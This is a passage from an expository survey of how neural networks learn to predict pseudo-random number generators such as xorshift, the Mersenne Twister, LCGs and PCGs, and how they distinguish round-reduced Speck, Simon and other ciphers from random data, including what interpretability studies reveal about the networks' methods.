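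A stronger test would disconnect the other 1,019 hidden units from output bit 0 and run the remaining five through all 16 settings. The five units would be sufficient if they still produced the XOR, and necessary if removing only them reduced accuracy on that bit to chance.

Hassan traced only one of the 32 output bits, and it was one of the simpler ones. The weights for output bit 11 formed a less clear pattern, and he suggests that this bit may need more training. By the generator's formula, bit 11 is one of only two output bits that depend on six inputs.

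### Two million numbers against 132

Gaussian elimination needs far less data than Hassan's network. To find the 128-bit mask for one output bit, it needs 128 independent equations, which 132 consecutive xorshift128 outputs always supply. The first four outputs form the first input, and the other 128 serve as labels. The same inputs work for all 32 output bits. Hassan's network used about 15,000 times as many outputs. He chose that amount to match the earlier experiment and doubts that the network needed them all.

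Elimination assumes that the rule is linear, while a ReLU network can also fit nonlinear rules. But Hassan also used prior knowledge, giving the network the last four outputs because he knew the generator's state consisted of four numbers. He concludes that such attacks require an understanding of the generator's design.

He also proposes a harder version of xorshift128, in which the seed determines which of the four numbers to combine and how far to shift them. A network trained on one seed would fail on most others. But for any one seed, the rule would still consist of shifts and XORs, so elimination would break it with about as few outputs as before.

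### The Mersenne Twister with help from its code

The Mersenne Twister is a much larger generator made of similar operations. Its state has 624 numbers of 32 bits each. A step called twisting computes each new state number from the ones 624, 623 and 227 steps back. A second step, tempering, scrambles the bits of a state number to produce an output.

The security company Fox-IT published a sequel to Hassan's experiment that used separate networks for the twisting and tempering steps. The twisting network predicted each new state number from the three it depends on. In early versions, the weights from 31 of the 96 input bits stayed close to zero, because the generator uses only the top bit of the first number. The final version dropped those 31 bits, leaving 65 inputs, and needed only 96 hidden units. The tempering network had 640 hidden units and reversed the tempering, recovering the state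 number from an output. Both networks trained on about five million examples and made no errors on a million examples from a new seed.

Fox-IT then reconstructed the twisting formula from the network's behaviour. The analysis set each input bit to 0 and then to 1 and recorded which output bits changed:

| Input bit | Output bits that change |
|---|---|
| Top bit of the first number | 30 |
| Lowest bit of the second number | 0–4, 6, 7, 12, 13, 15, 19, 24, 27, 28 and 31 |
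| Bits 1 to 30 of the second number | The bit one place lower |
| Top bit of the second number | None |
| Any bit of the third number | The bit in the same place |

The 15 output bits in the second row, written as a binary number, give the hexadecimal constant 9908B0DF, which appears in the generator's code. Fox-IT also chained the networks together to predict a new output from old ones and repeated the analysis. Eight bits of the output from 624 steps back each changed the same six bits of the new output, and the tempering formula implies exactly these two sets of bits.

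These results identify which inputs matter, but Fox-IT relied on the known design to conclude that XOR combines them. The same experiment could have tested whether the function is an XOR. Flipping any relevant bit of a parity always changes the result, while flipping one input of an AND changes it only when the other input is 1. If flipping any single relevant bit always changes a function's result, the function must be the parity of those bits or its opposite.

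Fox-IT's printed formula also contains a mistake. It shifts the top bit of the first number left, which pushes it out of the 32-bit word. According to the table, the bit should move right, from bit 31 to bit 30. The formula therefore gets bit 30 wrong whenever that top bit is 1, about half the time, even though the network it describes makes no errors. Testing the formula on fresh data would have exposed the mistake.

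Fox-IT relied heavily on knowledge of the generator to build its networks. It chose the three relevant numbers from the code, trained on internal states that an attacker cannot see, separated the two steps, and used the original code for the final tempering. Without this help, a network given the last 624 outputs would have 19,968 input bits. At least twelve of them affect output bit 30, so there are about 10⁴³ candidate masks, far too many for gradient training.

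*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) constructs a 17-layer transformer that can run the whole generator, provided it writes out intermediate steps. Li and Zeng also trained transformers on Mersenne Twister outputs cut down to 8, 12 or 16 bits, and accuracy on the training data reached nearly 100%. But the 8-bit sequences were only 256 numbers long, and the generator's recurrence uses values from as far as 624 steps back. The recurrence therefore cannot predict any number in such a sequence from the earlier ones, so the network almost certainly memorised the sequences.

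### Shift registers, Geffe and failed attempts

A linear feedback shift register is a simpler generator that outputs one bit at a time. It holds n bits, and at each step it shifts them along and fills the gap with the XOR of the bits at a few fixed positions, called taps. The standard algebraic attack, the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, needs about 2n output bits to find the taps.

Boancă's *Pseudorandom Number Generators, Perfect Learning and Model Visualization with Neural Networks* cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which networks predicted linear-feedback shift registers perfectly from fewer bits than the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm needs. Gupta and colleagues used special procedures to generate about 10,000 training patterns from the known bits. This is possible because the registers have few taps, a sparsity that Berlekamp–Massey does not use. For example, a 100-bit register with two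 taps has at most 4,950 candidate masks, and about 25 labels are usually enough to identify the right one.

The Geffe generator combines three registers nonlinearly, using the first register's bit to choose whether the output comes from the second or the third. The output is the third register's bit half the time and matches it by chance in half of the remaining cases, so the two agree 75% of the time. An attacker can therefore recover the third register separately. Boancă notes that traditional attacks may need only 37 output bits per bit of the longest register, while an earlier machine-learning attack used millions. Boancă's own network reaches up to 100% accuracy, but its input is the complete internal state of all three registers, which an attacker would not have.

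Some attempts fail completely. Boancă mentions a 2022 study by Zanin that produced no results, and a group of stream ciphers (generators designed for encryption) that machine learning has failed to predict. Most successes involve generators whose output bits depend on a few visible bits or on state that the experimenter supplies.

### Low bits that repeat

A linear congruential generator uses multiplication instead of XOR. It multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c and reduces the result modulo m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 0, the rule x → 5x + 3 gives:

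| | Values along the sequence | Repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 | 16 steps |
| Eights bit | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 16 steps |
| Fours bit | 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 8 steps |
| Twos bit | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 4 steps |
| Ones bit | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 2 steps |

The low bits repeat quickly because carries in addition and multiplication move only from lower bits to higher ones. The lowest k bits of the next number therefore depend only on the lowest k bits of the current one, so they form a smaller generator modulo 2ᵏ. If the full generator passes through all m numbers before repeating, as this one does, the k-th lowest bit repeats after exactly 2ᵏ steps. For m = 16 or any larger power of two, the generator passes through all m numbers when c is odd and a − 1 is divisible by 4.

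Larger jumps make the sequence simpler. Jumping eight steps leaves the lowest three bits unchanged and flips the top one. Jumping four steps adds 4 modulo 16, so every fourth number might run 3, 7, 11, 15. To predict the next number, one can look back a power-of-two number of steps, copy the low bits and work out the high bits from a much simpler sequence.

### How a transformer uses the repeats

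Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that transformers can learn to predict linear congruential generators, which compute each number x as (ax + c) mod m from the previous one. They trained a network on 100,000 sequences with m = 2048 but varying values of a and c, and tested it on values absent from training, so it had to use the earlier numbers in each sequence rather than one stored recurrence. A network with one layer and one attention head was enough to learn the task.

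As the network saw more of a sequence, its accuracy rose in jumps at positions that are powers of two. Tao and colleagues wrote the predictions in binary and found that the low bits became accurate first, with further bits following at each jump. Copying from 2ᵏ steps back would produce this pattern.

They found the same structure inside the network using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The strongest direction in the embedding separates odd numbers from even ones, and the next two sort numbers by their remainder modulo 4. Numbers that share more low bits have more similar embeddings. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so the input did not show the numbers' binary digits.

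To predict the number at position t, the attention head relies most on the number 2ᵏ steps back, where 2ᵏ is the largest power of two that fits within the sequence so far. It relies second most on the number half as far back, and more weakly on many others. At position 130, for example, it relies most on the number 128 steps back, which directly supplies seven of the eleven bits.

Tao and colleagues tested the role of these links by removing some from the trained network. With only the strongest link left, the network still copied the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones. Adding back the second-strongest link improved the copying, but predictions of the high bits remained poor. The weaker links are therefore necessary for the high bits, as the account predicts.

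The calculation after the attention step is less clear. Each hidden unit responds to a set of possible answers at regular intervals. The intervals differ between units, and their responses add up at the correct answer. The modular addition networks described earlier narrowed down the answer in a similar way. When the researchers added the units' contributions one after another, the correct answer gradually stood out. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, who studied addition, they do not give a formula for the units' values that one could substitute into the network.

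The network's method also differs from the obvious algebraic one. If m is known, three consecutive numbers are enough to find a and c. In the example above, 0, 3, 2 has differences 3 and −1, and each difference is a times the one before it. So 3a equals −1 modulo 16, which gives a = 5, and the first step gives c = 3. A network that solved these equations would be accurate from the fourth number on. The network's test accuracy instead rises gradually, at powers of two, so we can rule out this method without inspecting the weights.

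### Residue number systems

Binary digits help only with the factor 2 in a modulus. For other moduli, Tao and colleagues use a residue number system, which represents a number by its remainders when divided by factors of the modulus, as in the Chinese remainder theorem.

Take x → 13x + 5 modulo 36, where 36 = 4 × 9. Starting from 0, the sequence begins

0, 5, 34, 15, 20, 13, 30, 35, 28, 9.

The remainders modulo 4 repeat the cycle 0, 1, 2, 3, and the remainders modulo 9 repeat the cycle 0, 5, 7, 6, 2, 4, 3, 8, 1. To predict the next number, we look back four steps to 30, which leaves remainder 2 modulo 4, and nine steps to 5, which leaves remainder 5 modulo 9. The only number below 36 with both remainders is 14. The generator's formula gives the same result, since 13 × 9 + 5 = 122, which is 14 modulo 36. Ten numbers were enough to make this prediction, although the whole sequence takes 36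 steps to repeat.

Each remainder can be broken down further. The remainder modulo 9 has two base-3 digits, and the lower one repeats every three steps. Tao and colleagues found that the accuracy of networks trained with m = 7776, which is 2⁵ × 3⁵, again improved digit by digit, now in base 2 and base 3.

All the test sequences passed through the full cycle of m numbers. With a prime modulus, that is possible only if the multiplier a is 1, and the generator then just counts in steps of c. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about generators with a prime modulus and a larger multiplier, where the modulus has no smaller factors to exploit.

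### When the modulus is unknown

Tao and colleagues also trained transformers on many moduli at once and tested them on moduli absent from training. Performance dropped sharply with fewer than three layers. The networks first learned to continue training sequences whose cycles were short enough to repeat within the context, which needs only copying. Much later they learned the sequences with longer cycles, and accuracy on new moduli rose at the same time. Networks trained only on short cycles never generalised, while those trained only on long cycles generalised without the delay typical of grokking.

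In a four-layer network, different attention heads in the first layer sorted numbers by different remainders. One grouped them modulo 14, another modulo 4 and a third modulo 3. To test whether the network depended on these groupings, the researchers replaced one head's output with a constant average:

| Modulus | Head removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2352 = 2⁴ × 3 × 7² | Modulo 14 | Base-7 digits lost, base-2 and base-3 digits still above chance |
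| 2048 = 2¹¹ | Modulo 4 | All digits lost |
| 1800 = 2³ × 3² × 5² | Modulo 3 | Base-3 digits much worse, base-2 and base-5 digits largely intact |

As a control, they removed the modulo 3 head while the network was predicting sequences modulo 2048, a task that should not need that head. Predictions of most bits got only slightly worse, and some improved at certain positions. Without this control, the losses in the table might have meant only that the network is fragile.

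Another head in the first layer drew only on the largest numbers so far in the sequence, and its output resembled the embedding of the largest one, which gives a rough estimate of the modulus. To check this, Tao and colleagues patched the head's output from a sequence modulo 1024 into a run on a sequence modulo 2048. The network then often predicted numbers below 1024. Patching other heads sometimes disrupted the predictions but never had this effect. The shift to smaller numbers is stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy, because the patch changed the predictions in the specific way the explanation requires.

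The largest number seen is usually a little below the modulus, so the network still needs the exact value. The researchers suggest that the repeating low bits supply the correction. If the largest number is 2033 and the lowest five bits repeat cleanly, the modulus should be a multiple of 32, and the next multiple of 32 above 2033 is 2048. This is their argument for how the network could find the modulus, and they say the detailed mechanism for the higher digits remains unclear.

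For larger moduli, they split each number into base-256 digits, lowest first, so the network needs only 256 symbols. A two-layer network then reached 100% accuracy for a known modulus of 2³². The context it needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times larger needs about twice as many numbers. For unseen moduli, they succeeded with moduli up to 2¹⁶. Base 256 worked better for powers of 2, and base 243, which is 3⁵, worked better for powers of 3. The choice of base therefore provides part of the representation that the small networks had to learn in training.

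### Generators that hide their low bits

Permuted congruential generators (PCGs) remove the weakness in the low bits. NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, uses one by default. The internal state still follows x → ax + c modulo a power of two, but each output is a scrambled part of the state.

In one version with a 16-bit state and an 8-bit output, the generator XORs the upper and lower halves of the state, then rotates the result right by the number in the state's top three bits. Suppose the state is 01100001 00001101. The XOR of the halves is 01101100, and the top three bits, 011, give a rotation of 3. This moves the last three bits to the front, producing 10001101. The XOR mixes each fast-repeating low bit with a slower-repeating high bit. The rotation then moves each mixed bit to a position that depends on the slowest-repeating bits, so every output bit takes the full m steps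 to repeat.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on this version, two others that select or shift the bits differently, and a truncated generator that outputs only the top bits of the state. With a 16-bit state, a network trained on one type predicted new sequences almost perfectly after 128 numbers. A single network trained on all four types was over 90% accurate after 512 numbers. Even when a truncated generator produced only one bit per step, the network predicted it with 95% accuracy at the 256th step.

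Accuracy again rose in steps at powers of two, and the first layer's attention was strongest at distances of 64, 128 and 256. The scrambling therefore leaves some trace of the repeating bits, although Tao and Barkeshli did not identify it. For the version in the example, the context needed for 90% accuracy was about half the square root of m, which is 128 numbers for a 16-bit state. At that distance, the lower half of the state has returned to its old value except for its top bit, which has flipped. This near-repetition may make prediction possible.

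### Starting with smaller moduli

Training became much harder as the state grew. With a 20-bit state, a network that started from random weights still had only 4% accuracy after 75,000 training steps. Tao and Barkeshli solved this with a curriculum, in which easier examples come first. They started from a network trained on an 18-bit state and at first drew 1% of the training sequences from the smaller generator, reducing this share to zero during training. The network reached 97% accuracy on the 20-bit state after 640 numbers. With the same procedure, they reached 92.6% on a 22-bit state after 1,279 numbers.

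The smaller generator seems to help in more than one way. Mixing in a few of its sequences improved accuracy on the larger one even when the network did not learn to predict the smaller one. Starting from a network already trained on the smaller generator helped more. Tao and Barkeshli compared each layer's weights during training with their final values and found that the embedding settled first. A network that starts with a trained embedding can skip this stage, but they also transferred the other layers' weights, so the experiment does not isolate the embedding's contribution.

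### Patterns that survive rotation

In the embedding for the version with rotation, the strongest direction corresponds to the number of zeros in the output, and the second to the number of separate runs of zeros, counted as if the two ends of the string were joined. The outputs 00011111, 00111110 and 10001111 all have three zeros in one run, so they fall into the same cluster. Rotating a string changes neither count, so these features remain usable even if the network has not determined how far the generator rotated its output. The same clusters appeared for larger states.

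Whether the count of zeros is odd or even also gives the parity of all 16 bits of the hidden state, because neither the XOR of the two halves nor the rotation changes that parity. In the example, the state has six ones and the output has four, both even.

It is unclear how much the network relies on these features. The first four directions together account for only about 15% of the variation in the embedding, and Tao and Barkeshli did not remove them to see whether accuracy fell. A network trained on all types of generator at once formed a different pattern, with odd and even numbers in separate bands.

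Tao and Barkeshli did remove single attention heads from that combined network. Two heads in its last layer mattered for predicting the truncated generator but hardly at all for the version with rotation, and the reverse was true of two others. So some heads specialise in one type of generator, but this test does not show what they compute. They leave a full account of the mechanism to future work, so there is good evidence that networks can predict new PCG sequences, but the algorithm the networks use has not been recovered.

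### The distance to generators in use

Tao and Barkeshli compare their networks with a brute-force search through every multiplier, increment and starting state. They estimate that this search takes about 3.75 × m^2.5 operations, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for a 22-bit state. By their formula for training compute, the last stage of training for that size takes about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly ninety times as many. The trained network needs only about 10¹¹ operations per sequence, so training and using it takes less computation than brute force only when predicting around a hundred sequences or more.

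They also point out that their networks succeed without being given the multiplier, which published attacks on PCGs require. But the networks need millions of training sequences, and producing these requires knowing the generator's design and state size.

NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state and a 64-bit output. If the square-root rule continued to hold, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ consecutive outputs to predict the next one reliably. When the multiplier is known, the classical attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues recovers the state of a generator of this size from 64 outputs, in at most about 20,000 hours of processor time.

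## What networks learn from the output of reduced block ciphers

A block cipher encrypts a fixed number of bits at a time under a secret key by repeating a simple step called a round. Each round mixes in more key bits, so a network cannot predict the output as it can for many pseudo-random number generators. Researchers therefore remove most of the rounds and give the network an easier task, telling the cipher's output from random data.

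Gohr (2019), in *Improving Attacks on Round-Reduced Speck32/64 using Deep Learning*, did this with Speck32/64, a cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. It has 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds. The cipher splits each block into two 16-bit halves, L and R, and a round with the 16-bit round key k computes

new L = ((L >>> 7) + R) XOR k

new R = (R <<< 2) XOR new L

Here >>> and <<< rotate the bits, so that bits leaving one end come back at the other, and + is addition modulo 2¹⁶. Its carries are the only nonlinear part of the cipher. If XOR replaced the addition, Gaussian elimination would break all 22 rounds.

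### How a difference travels through the cipher

Gohr's network classifies pairs of ciphertexts. For half of the examples, the real pairs, he took two plaintexts that differ only in bit 6 of the left half and encrypted both under the same random key. For the other half, he encrypted two unrelated plaintexts.

Pairs are useful because XORing the same key into two values leaves their difference unchanged: (x XOR k) XOR (x′ XOR k) = x XOR x′. Rotation only moves the difference to other positions. Addition can change it, because of carries. Take the four-bit numbers x = 0100 and x′ = 0101, whose difference is 0001, and add the same y to both. With y = 0010, the sums are 0110 and 0111, and the difference is still 0001. With y = 0011, the sums are 0111 and 1000, and the difference is 1111. Over all choices of x and y, the probabilities are:

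| Output difference | 0001 | 0011 | 0111 | 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

This is part of a difference distribution table (DDT), which gives the probability of every output difference for every input difference.

Carries don't spread Gohr's starting difference in the first round. The rotation by seven places moves it to the top bit, where any carry drops out of the 16-bit word, so after the round each half differs in exactly its top bit. In the second round, the left half's difference rotates down to bit 8, and carries begin to spread it.

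Gohr calculated the probabilities of all possible output differences after five to eight rounds, treating the rounds as independent. Unrelated plaintexts produce each nonzero difference with probability 1/(2³² − 1), so the DDT classifier labels a pair as real if its difference is likelier than that. If the table is exact, nobody who sees only the difference can do better. Gohr's network, which has about 100,000 weights and trained on ten million pairs, nevertheless did:

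| Rounds | DDT classifier | Gohr's network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Even accuracy slightly above the 50% expected from guessing helps an attacker who has many pairs. *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021) combined a network's scores for 100 pairs encrypted under one key, which raised accuracy at seven rounds from 61.2% to 99.7%.

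### Hiding everything but the difference

The network receives both ciphertexts, whereas the DDT classifier uses only their XOR. To test whether this matters, Gohr XORed one random 32-bit string into both ciphertexts of a real pair. This preserves their difference and randomises everything else. He then gave the trained networks a mix of altered and unaltered real pairs.

A classifier that uses only the difference would score 50% on this test. Without retraining, the networks scored 70.7% at five rounds, 60.6% at six, 55.1% at seven and 50.7% at eight, so they use something besides the difference.

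Benamira and colleagues trained networks on the difference alone and obtained accuracies of 90.6%, 75.4% and 58.3% for five, six and seven rounds, slightly below the DDT classifier. Wang, Wang and Sun (2024) repeated this in *Investigating and Enhancing the Neural Distinguisher for Differential Cryptanalysis* and got nearly the same figures.

Gohr also XORed one random 16-bit word into both halves of both ciphertexts in a pair, and the networks could not tell the altered pairs from unaltered ones. The last round key enters the left half directly and the right half through the left, so XORing the same word into both halves has the same effect as changing that key. A network could detect the change only by exploiting relations between the round keys.

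The XOR of a ciphertext's two halves survives this change because the last key cancels out. By the second formula, L XOR R equals the previous right half rotated by two places, so anyone with a ciphertext can recover half of the state before the last round without knowing the key. Bao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis*, confirmed that the extra information lies in this XOR. They trained networks on six-round ciphertext pairs after randomising the left and right halves with separate words, which destroys the XOR of the halves but keeps the differences between the ciphertexts. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 75.6%, about the level of the DDT.

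### Conditions in earlier rounds

Benamira and colleagues looked for the rule by studying real five-round pairs that Gohr's network scored above 0.9. For each of the most common differences among these pairs, they generated 10,000 random pairs with that difference. The DDT classifier gives all pairs with the same difference the same label, but the network typically accepted about 75% of them, and fewer than 40% for a few differences.

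They then used the known keys to undo one or two rounds and found strong patterns in the differences there. Two rounds before the output, real pairs usually had the difference

10\*\*\*\*\*00\*\*\*\*\*00 in the left half and 10\*\*\*\*\*00\*\*\*\*\*10 in the right half,

where \* can be either bit. About 88% of real pairs meet this condition, and the network accepted 99.3% of those. Since it accepts 90.4% of real pairs overall, it must accept only about a quarter of the real pairs that do not meet the condition. At six rounds the match is looser. The corresponding condition holds for half of the real pairs, and the network accepts nearly all of these, but it also accepts about 45% of the rest.

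Benamira and colleagues concluded that the network relies on the differences one round before the output, and even more on those two rounds before. But a pair that follows the usual path through the early rounds also tends to end with a likely difference, so a classifier could favour these pairs without computing anything about earlier rounds. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained only on differences also recognise pairs with likely differences one or two rounds earlier. These earlier differences therefore describe which pairs the network accepts, but they don't explain why it outperforms the difference distribution table (DDT).

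The conditions help explain which starting differences work well. The best single path through five rounds starts from another difference and has probability 2⁻⁹, compared with 2⁻¹³ for the best path from Gohr's difference. A network trained on that other difference reached only about 76% accuracy. The network can use every output difference, so one likely path matters less than how concentrated the output differences are overall. Gohr's difference has the most likely paths through three and four rounds, which leaves strong patterns shortly before the output.

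### Rebuilding the classifier without a network

Benamira and colleagues tested their account by building a distinguisher for Speck that contains no neural network. For a target of r rounds, it works as follows:

1. Encrypt ten million pairs for r − 1 rounds and count how often each difference occurs, keeping only 26 of the 32 bits that describe it.
2. Given an r-round ciphertext pair, undo the last round with all 4,096 values of the 12 key bits that affect those positions.
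3. Look up the 4,096 resulting differences in the table and average their probabilities.
4. Label the pair as real if the average exceeds 2⁻²⁶, the value for random data.

This scored 93.0% at five rounds and 78.8% at six, both within 0.1 percentage points of Gohr's network. At seven rounds it scored 60.3%, only about halfway from the DDT's score to the network's.

The two classifiers also gave the same label to 97.6% of individual pairs at five rounds and 95.0% at six. If their errors were independent, these figures would be only about 87% and 67%. This agreement is better evidence than the totals alone, but both classifiers use the difference, so some of the agreement must come from that. Comparing the network's labels with those of the plain DDT classifier would show how much.

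Benamira and colleagues also replaced the network piece by piece with simpler machine learning. In its first layer, they found combinations of the XOR of the two ciphertexts' left halves, the XOR of the two halves within each ciphertext, and the XOR of those last two values. To check this, they retrained the network with on-off units in that layer, which kept accuracy the same and let them write each unit as a short logical formula.

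About 150 tables replaced the middle layers. Each table covers 16 or 18 of the 64 bits in these combinations and gives the probability that a pair is real for each setting of those bits. A set of decision trees then combines the 150 probabilities into one answer. This method's accuracy was 92.3% at five rounds and 77.9% at six, between that of the DDT and that of the network. Without the tables, decision trees working directly on the raw ciphertexts reached only 76.3% at five rounds.

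The rebuilt classifier is easier to read than the network but still depends on it, because Benamira and colleagues chose the bits for each table using methods that estimate how much each input bit affects the network's score. Their paper probably reverses the rebuilt classifier's accuracy figures for real and random pairs. They report 97.5% agreement with the network at five rounds, but list the rebuilt classifier as recognising 95.5% of real pairs and 89.1% of random ones, against 90.4% and 95.4% for the network. Those rates would limit agreement to about 94%. Swapping the rebuilt classifier's two figures removes the conflict at both five and six rounds.

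### What the known half of the state adds

Bao and colleagues worked out how the XOR of a ciphertext's halves improves on the DDT. In the last round of Speck, the cipher adds two numbers, x (the rotated left half) and y (the right half). The attacker can recover y for both ciphertexts, and so the difference in y. The attacker can also see the difference in the sum, because the key cancels. The difference in x is unknown, but some values are more common in real pairs.

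The four-bit example above shows why y matters. If x and x′ differ only in their lowest bit, the DDT gives the output difference 0001 a probability of one half. This is an average over even and odd values of y. The difference is always 0001 when y is even, because adding y to the even one of x and x′ gives an even sum, so adding it to the other changes only the last bit. When y is odd, the difference is never 0001, so someone who knows y can tell whether the difference will be 0001.

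Similar rules hold at higher positions, where the carry often depends on one or two neighbouring bits of y. Each rule that applies either doubles the DDT's probability or reduces it to zero. Bao and colleagues used the rules in two ways. In the simpler method, they guessed the most likely difference in x and corrected the DDT's probability wherever a rule applied. In the slower one, they went through every possible difference in x, calculated its probability given y, and combined the results with the DDT for one round fewer.

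| Classifier | 5 rounds | 6 rounds | 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT alone | 91.1% | 75.8% | 59.1% |
| DDT with simple rules (Bao and colleagues) | 92.2% | 76.6% | 59.6% |
| Tables and decision trees (Benamira and colleagues) | 92.3% | 77.9% | not given |
| Gohr's network | 92.9% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| Trying last-round keys (Benamira and colleagues) | 93.0% | 78.8% | 60.3% |
| Full calculation with y (Bao and colleagues) | 93.6% | 79.5% | 62.4% |

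The full calculation and the method that tries every last-round key find the same quantity. With y known, each guess of the key gives a value for the sum and hence for x, so averaging over keys amounts to averaging over the unknown x. When Bao and colleagues tried all the keys with an exact DDT, they also got 62.4% at seven rounds, so the shortfall in Benamira and colleagues' version probably comes from its approximate table rather than a missing idea.

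Gohr's network achieves between two thirds and four fifths of the improvement that knowing y makes possible. Bao and colleagues tested whether the network already uses the rules by applying the simple corrections to its scores. The same corrections had improved the DDT, but they did not improve the network's accuracy and lowered it slightly at five to seven rounds. This suggests that the network already uses the rules or something equivalent.

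They also changed the cipher by omitting the key from the last round. The attacker can then see the sum as well as y and undo the round. As expected, the network did about as well as the DDT does with one round fewer.

### Why Simon gives a different answer

Simon32/64, published together with Speck, uses AND where Speck uses addition:

new L = ((L <<< 1) AND (L <<< 8)) XOR (L <<< 2) XOR R XOR k

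new R = L

Bao and colleagues cite Gohr, Leander and Neumann's finding that the same kind of network can get its full accuracy on Simon from differential features alone. The difference between the two ciphers' round functions explains the apparent contradiction with the result for Speck.

In Simon, the right half of the ciphertext is the left half from before the last round, which is the only input to the AND. An attacker can therefore calculate the output of the AND for both ciphertexts. XORing this output and the rotated term with the left half of each ciphertext leaves the earlier right half XORed with the round key. The key cancels in the difference between the two, so the attacker gets the exact difference one round earlier.

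Each half of the earlier state has a different round key XORed into it, so if the round keys are independent, the values add no information beyond the differences. An r-round network for Simon should therefore match the DDT for r − 1 rounds, and Bao and colleagues report that it comes close. In Speck, by contrast, the ciphertext reveals only one of the two numbers added, so the earlier difference remains uncertain and its probabilities still depend on the value of y.

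Two other ciphers fit this explanation. GIFT adds key bits to only half of its 64-bit state in each round, so the ciphertext reveals half of the output of the last nonlinear step. At five rounds, networks scored 84.3% on differences alone and 90.0% on full ciphertexts. Bao and colleagues combined a network trained on a slightly shortened version of the cipher with a table that uses the visible bits, and this scored 90.1%. AES adds a key to the whole state, so the ciphertext values should add nothing beyond their difference. On three rounds of a 16-bit version of AES, Benamira and colleagues' network scored 61.0%, while a DDT estimated from the same number of pairs scored 62.3%. The network also gave similar scores to all pairs with the same difference.

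| Cipher | What the ciphertext reveals about the last nonlinear step | What the network can use |
|---|---|---|
| Speck | One of the two numbers added | Differences and the value of that number |
| Simon | The whole input | Differences one round earlier |
| GIFT | Half of the output bits | Differences and the values of those bits |
| Small AES | Only the difference | Differences |

### When the network beat the calculation

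In one experiment, Bao and colleagues' network did better than their full calculation, and the gap led them to find a feature they had missed. They encrypted the same plaintext under two keys with a known difference, a setting called related-key cryptanalysis. They used only keys whose round keys differ in a specified way.

Two versions of this nine-round experiment were identical except for the difference between the last round keys. Changing that difference only shifts the ciphertext difference by a known amount, so accuracy should be the same, and the calculation gave 75.7% for both. The network scored 75.4% on one version and 77.3% on the other.

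To locate the extra information, they again XORed a random word into both halves of each ciphertext, which acts like a new last-round key. Networks trained on these pairs scored 75.3% on the first version and 75.4% on the second, so the advantage must have come from the key. Bao and colleagues traced it to the restriction on the keys, which in the better version forces one bit of the last round key to be 1, whereas the calculation had treated this key as uniformly random.

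### Which parts of the network and which bits matter

Gohr's full network stacks ten blocks of layers. *NNBits* (Hambitzer, Gerault and colleagues, 2023) reports that a version with a single block scores 78.3% at six rounds, only half a point below the full network, so the rule it learns does not need much depth.

Hambitzer and colleagues trained many networks to predict some bits of a sequence from the others, to find which bits are predictable. They then built a distinguisher that uses only whether each bit's prediction was right or wrong. At six rounds its accuracy was 78.1%, so information about single bits is enough to nearly match the one-block network. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two classify the same pairs correctly.

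Wang and colleagues instead scrambled relations between bits inside the ciphertext pairs. They found that the networks' advantage over networks given only the ciphertext differences depends on relations between certain bits. The order of importance of the bits was the same for networks that receive several pairs at once as for networks that receive one. When they scrambled one pair out of several, accuracy fell to that of a network given one fewer pair. Networks that receive several pairs therefore seem to process each pair largely separately and combine the results.

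All these studies change the inputs, retrain the network or replace parts of it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have intervened on the internal activations of a trained cipher distinguisher. The rules for y suggest a way to do this with two ciphertext pairs that have the same difference but opposite values of a bit of y that decides whether that difference is possible. Taking the activations that encode this bit when the network processes one pair, and patching them in when it processes the other, should reverse its answer. *deep speck*, the code for Gohr's paper, includes his trained networks for five to eight rounds, so the test would not require training new ones.

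### XORs over whole sets of ciphertexts

Integral distinguishers use sets of plaintexts instead of pairs. The attacker lets a few plaintext bits take every possible value, keeps the others fixed, and XORs all the ciphertexts. Suppose an output bit equals ab XOR c, where ab is the product of two bits, and a, b and c take all eight combinations of values. The product ab is 1 twice and c is 1 four times, so the total XOR is 0. The total could be 1 only if the formula contained the product abc. After a few rounds of a cipher, some output bits still lack the product of all the varied bits, so their XOR is 0 under every key. For random data, the XOR of an output bit is 0 half the time.

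Cryptographers can use parity sets to track such properties through a cipher. The parity set of a collection of bit strings lists the products of bits whose XOR over the collection is 1. For the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, only the product of both bits is in the parity set, because it is 1 only for 11.

Zahednejad and Li (2020), in *An Improved Integral distinguisher scheme based on Deep Learning*, applied neural networks to integral attacks on several ciphers, including Speck32/64. If a network receives the raw ciphertexts, the integral property is the parity of one bit from each ciphertext. For 16 ciphertexts of 32 bits, 16 of the 512 input bits are relevant, which gives about 10³⁰ candidate masks. Gradient training has no realistic chance of finding this parity unless the input format or the architecture already groups the relevant bits.

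A network might succeed on such sets without using the integral property, because the sets also contain many pairs of plaintexts with fixed differences. Replacing one ciphertext with a random string would help show which the network uses, because it would break the integral property, which depends on the XOR over the whole set, but leave most of the pairs intact.

### How far these attacks reach

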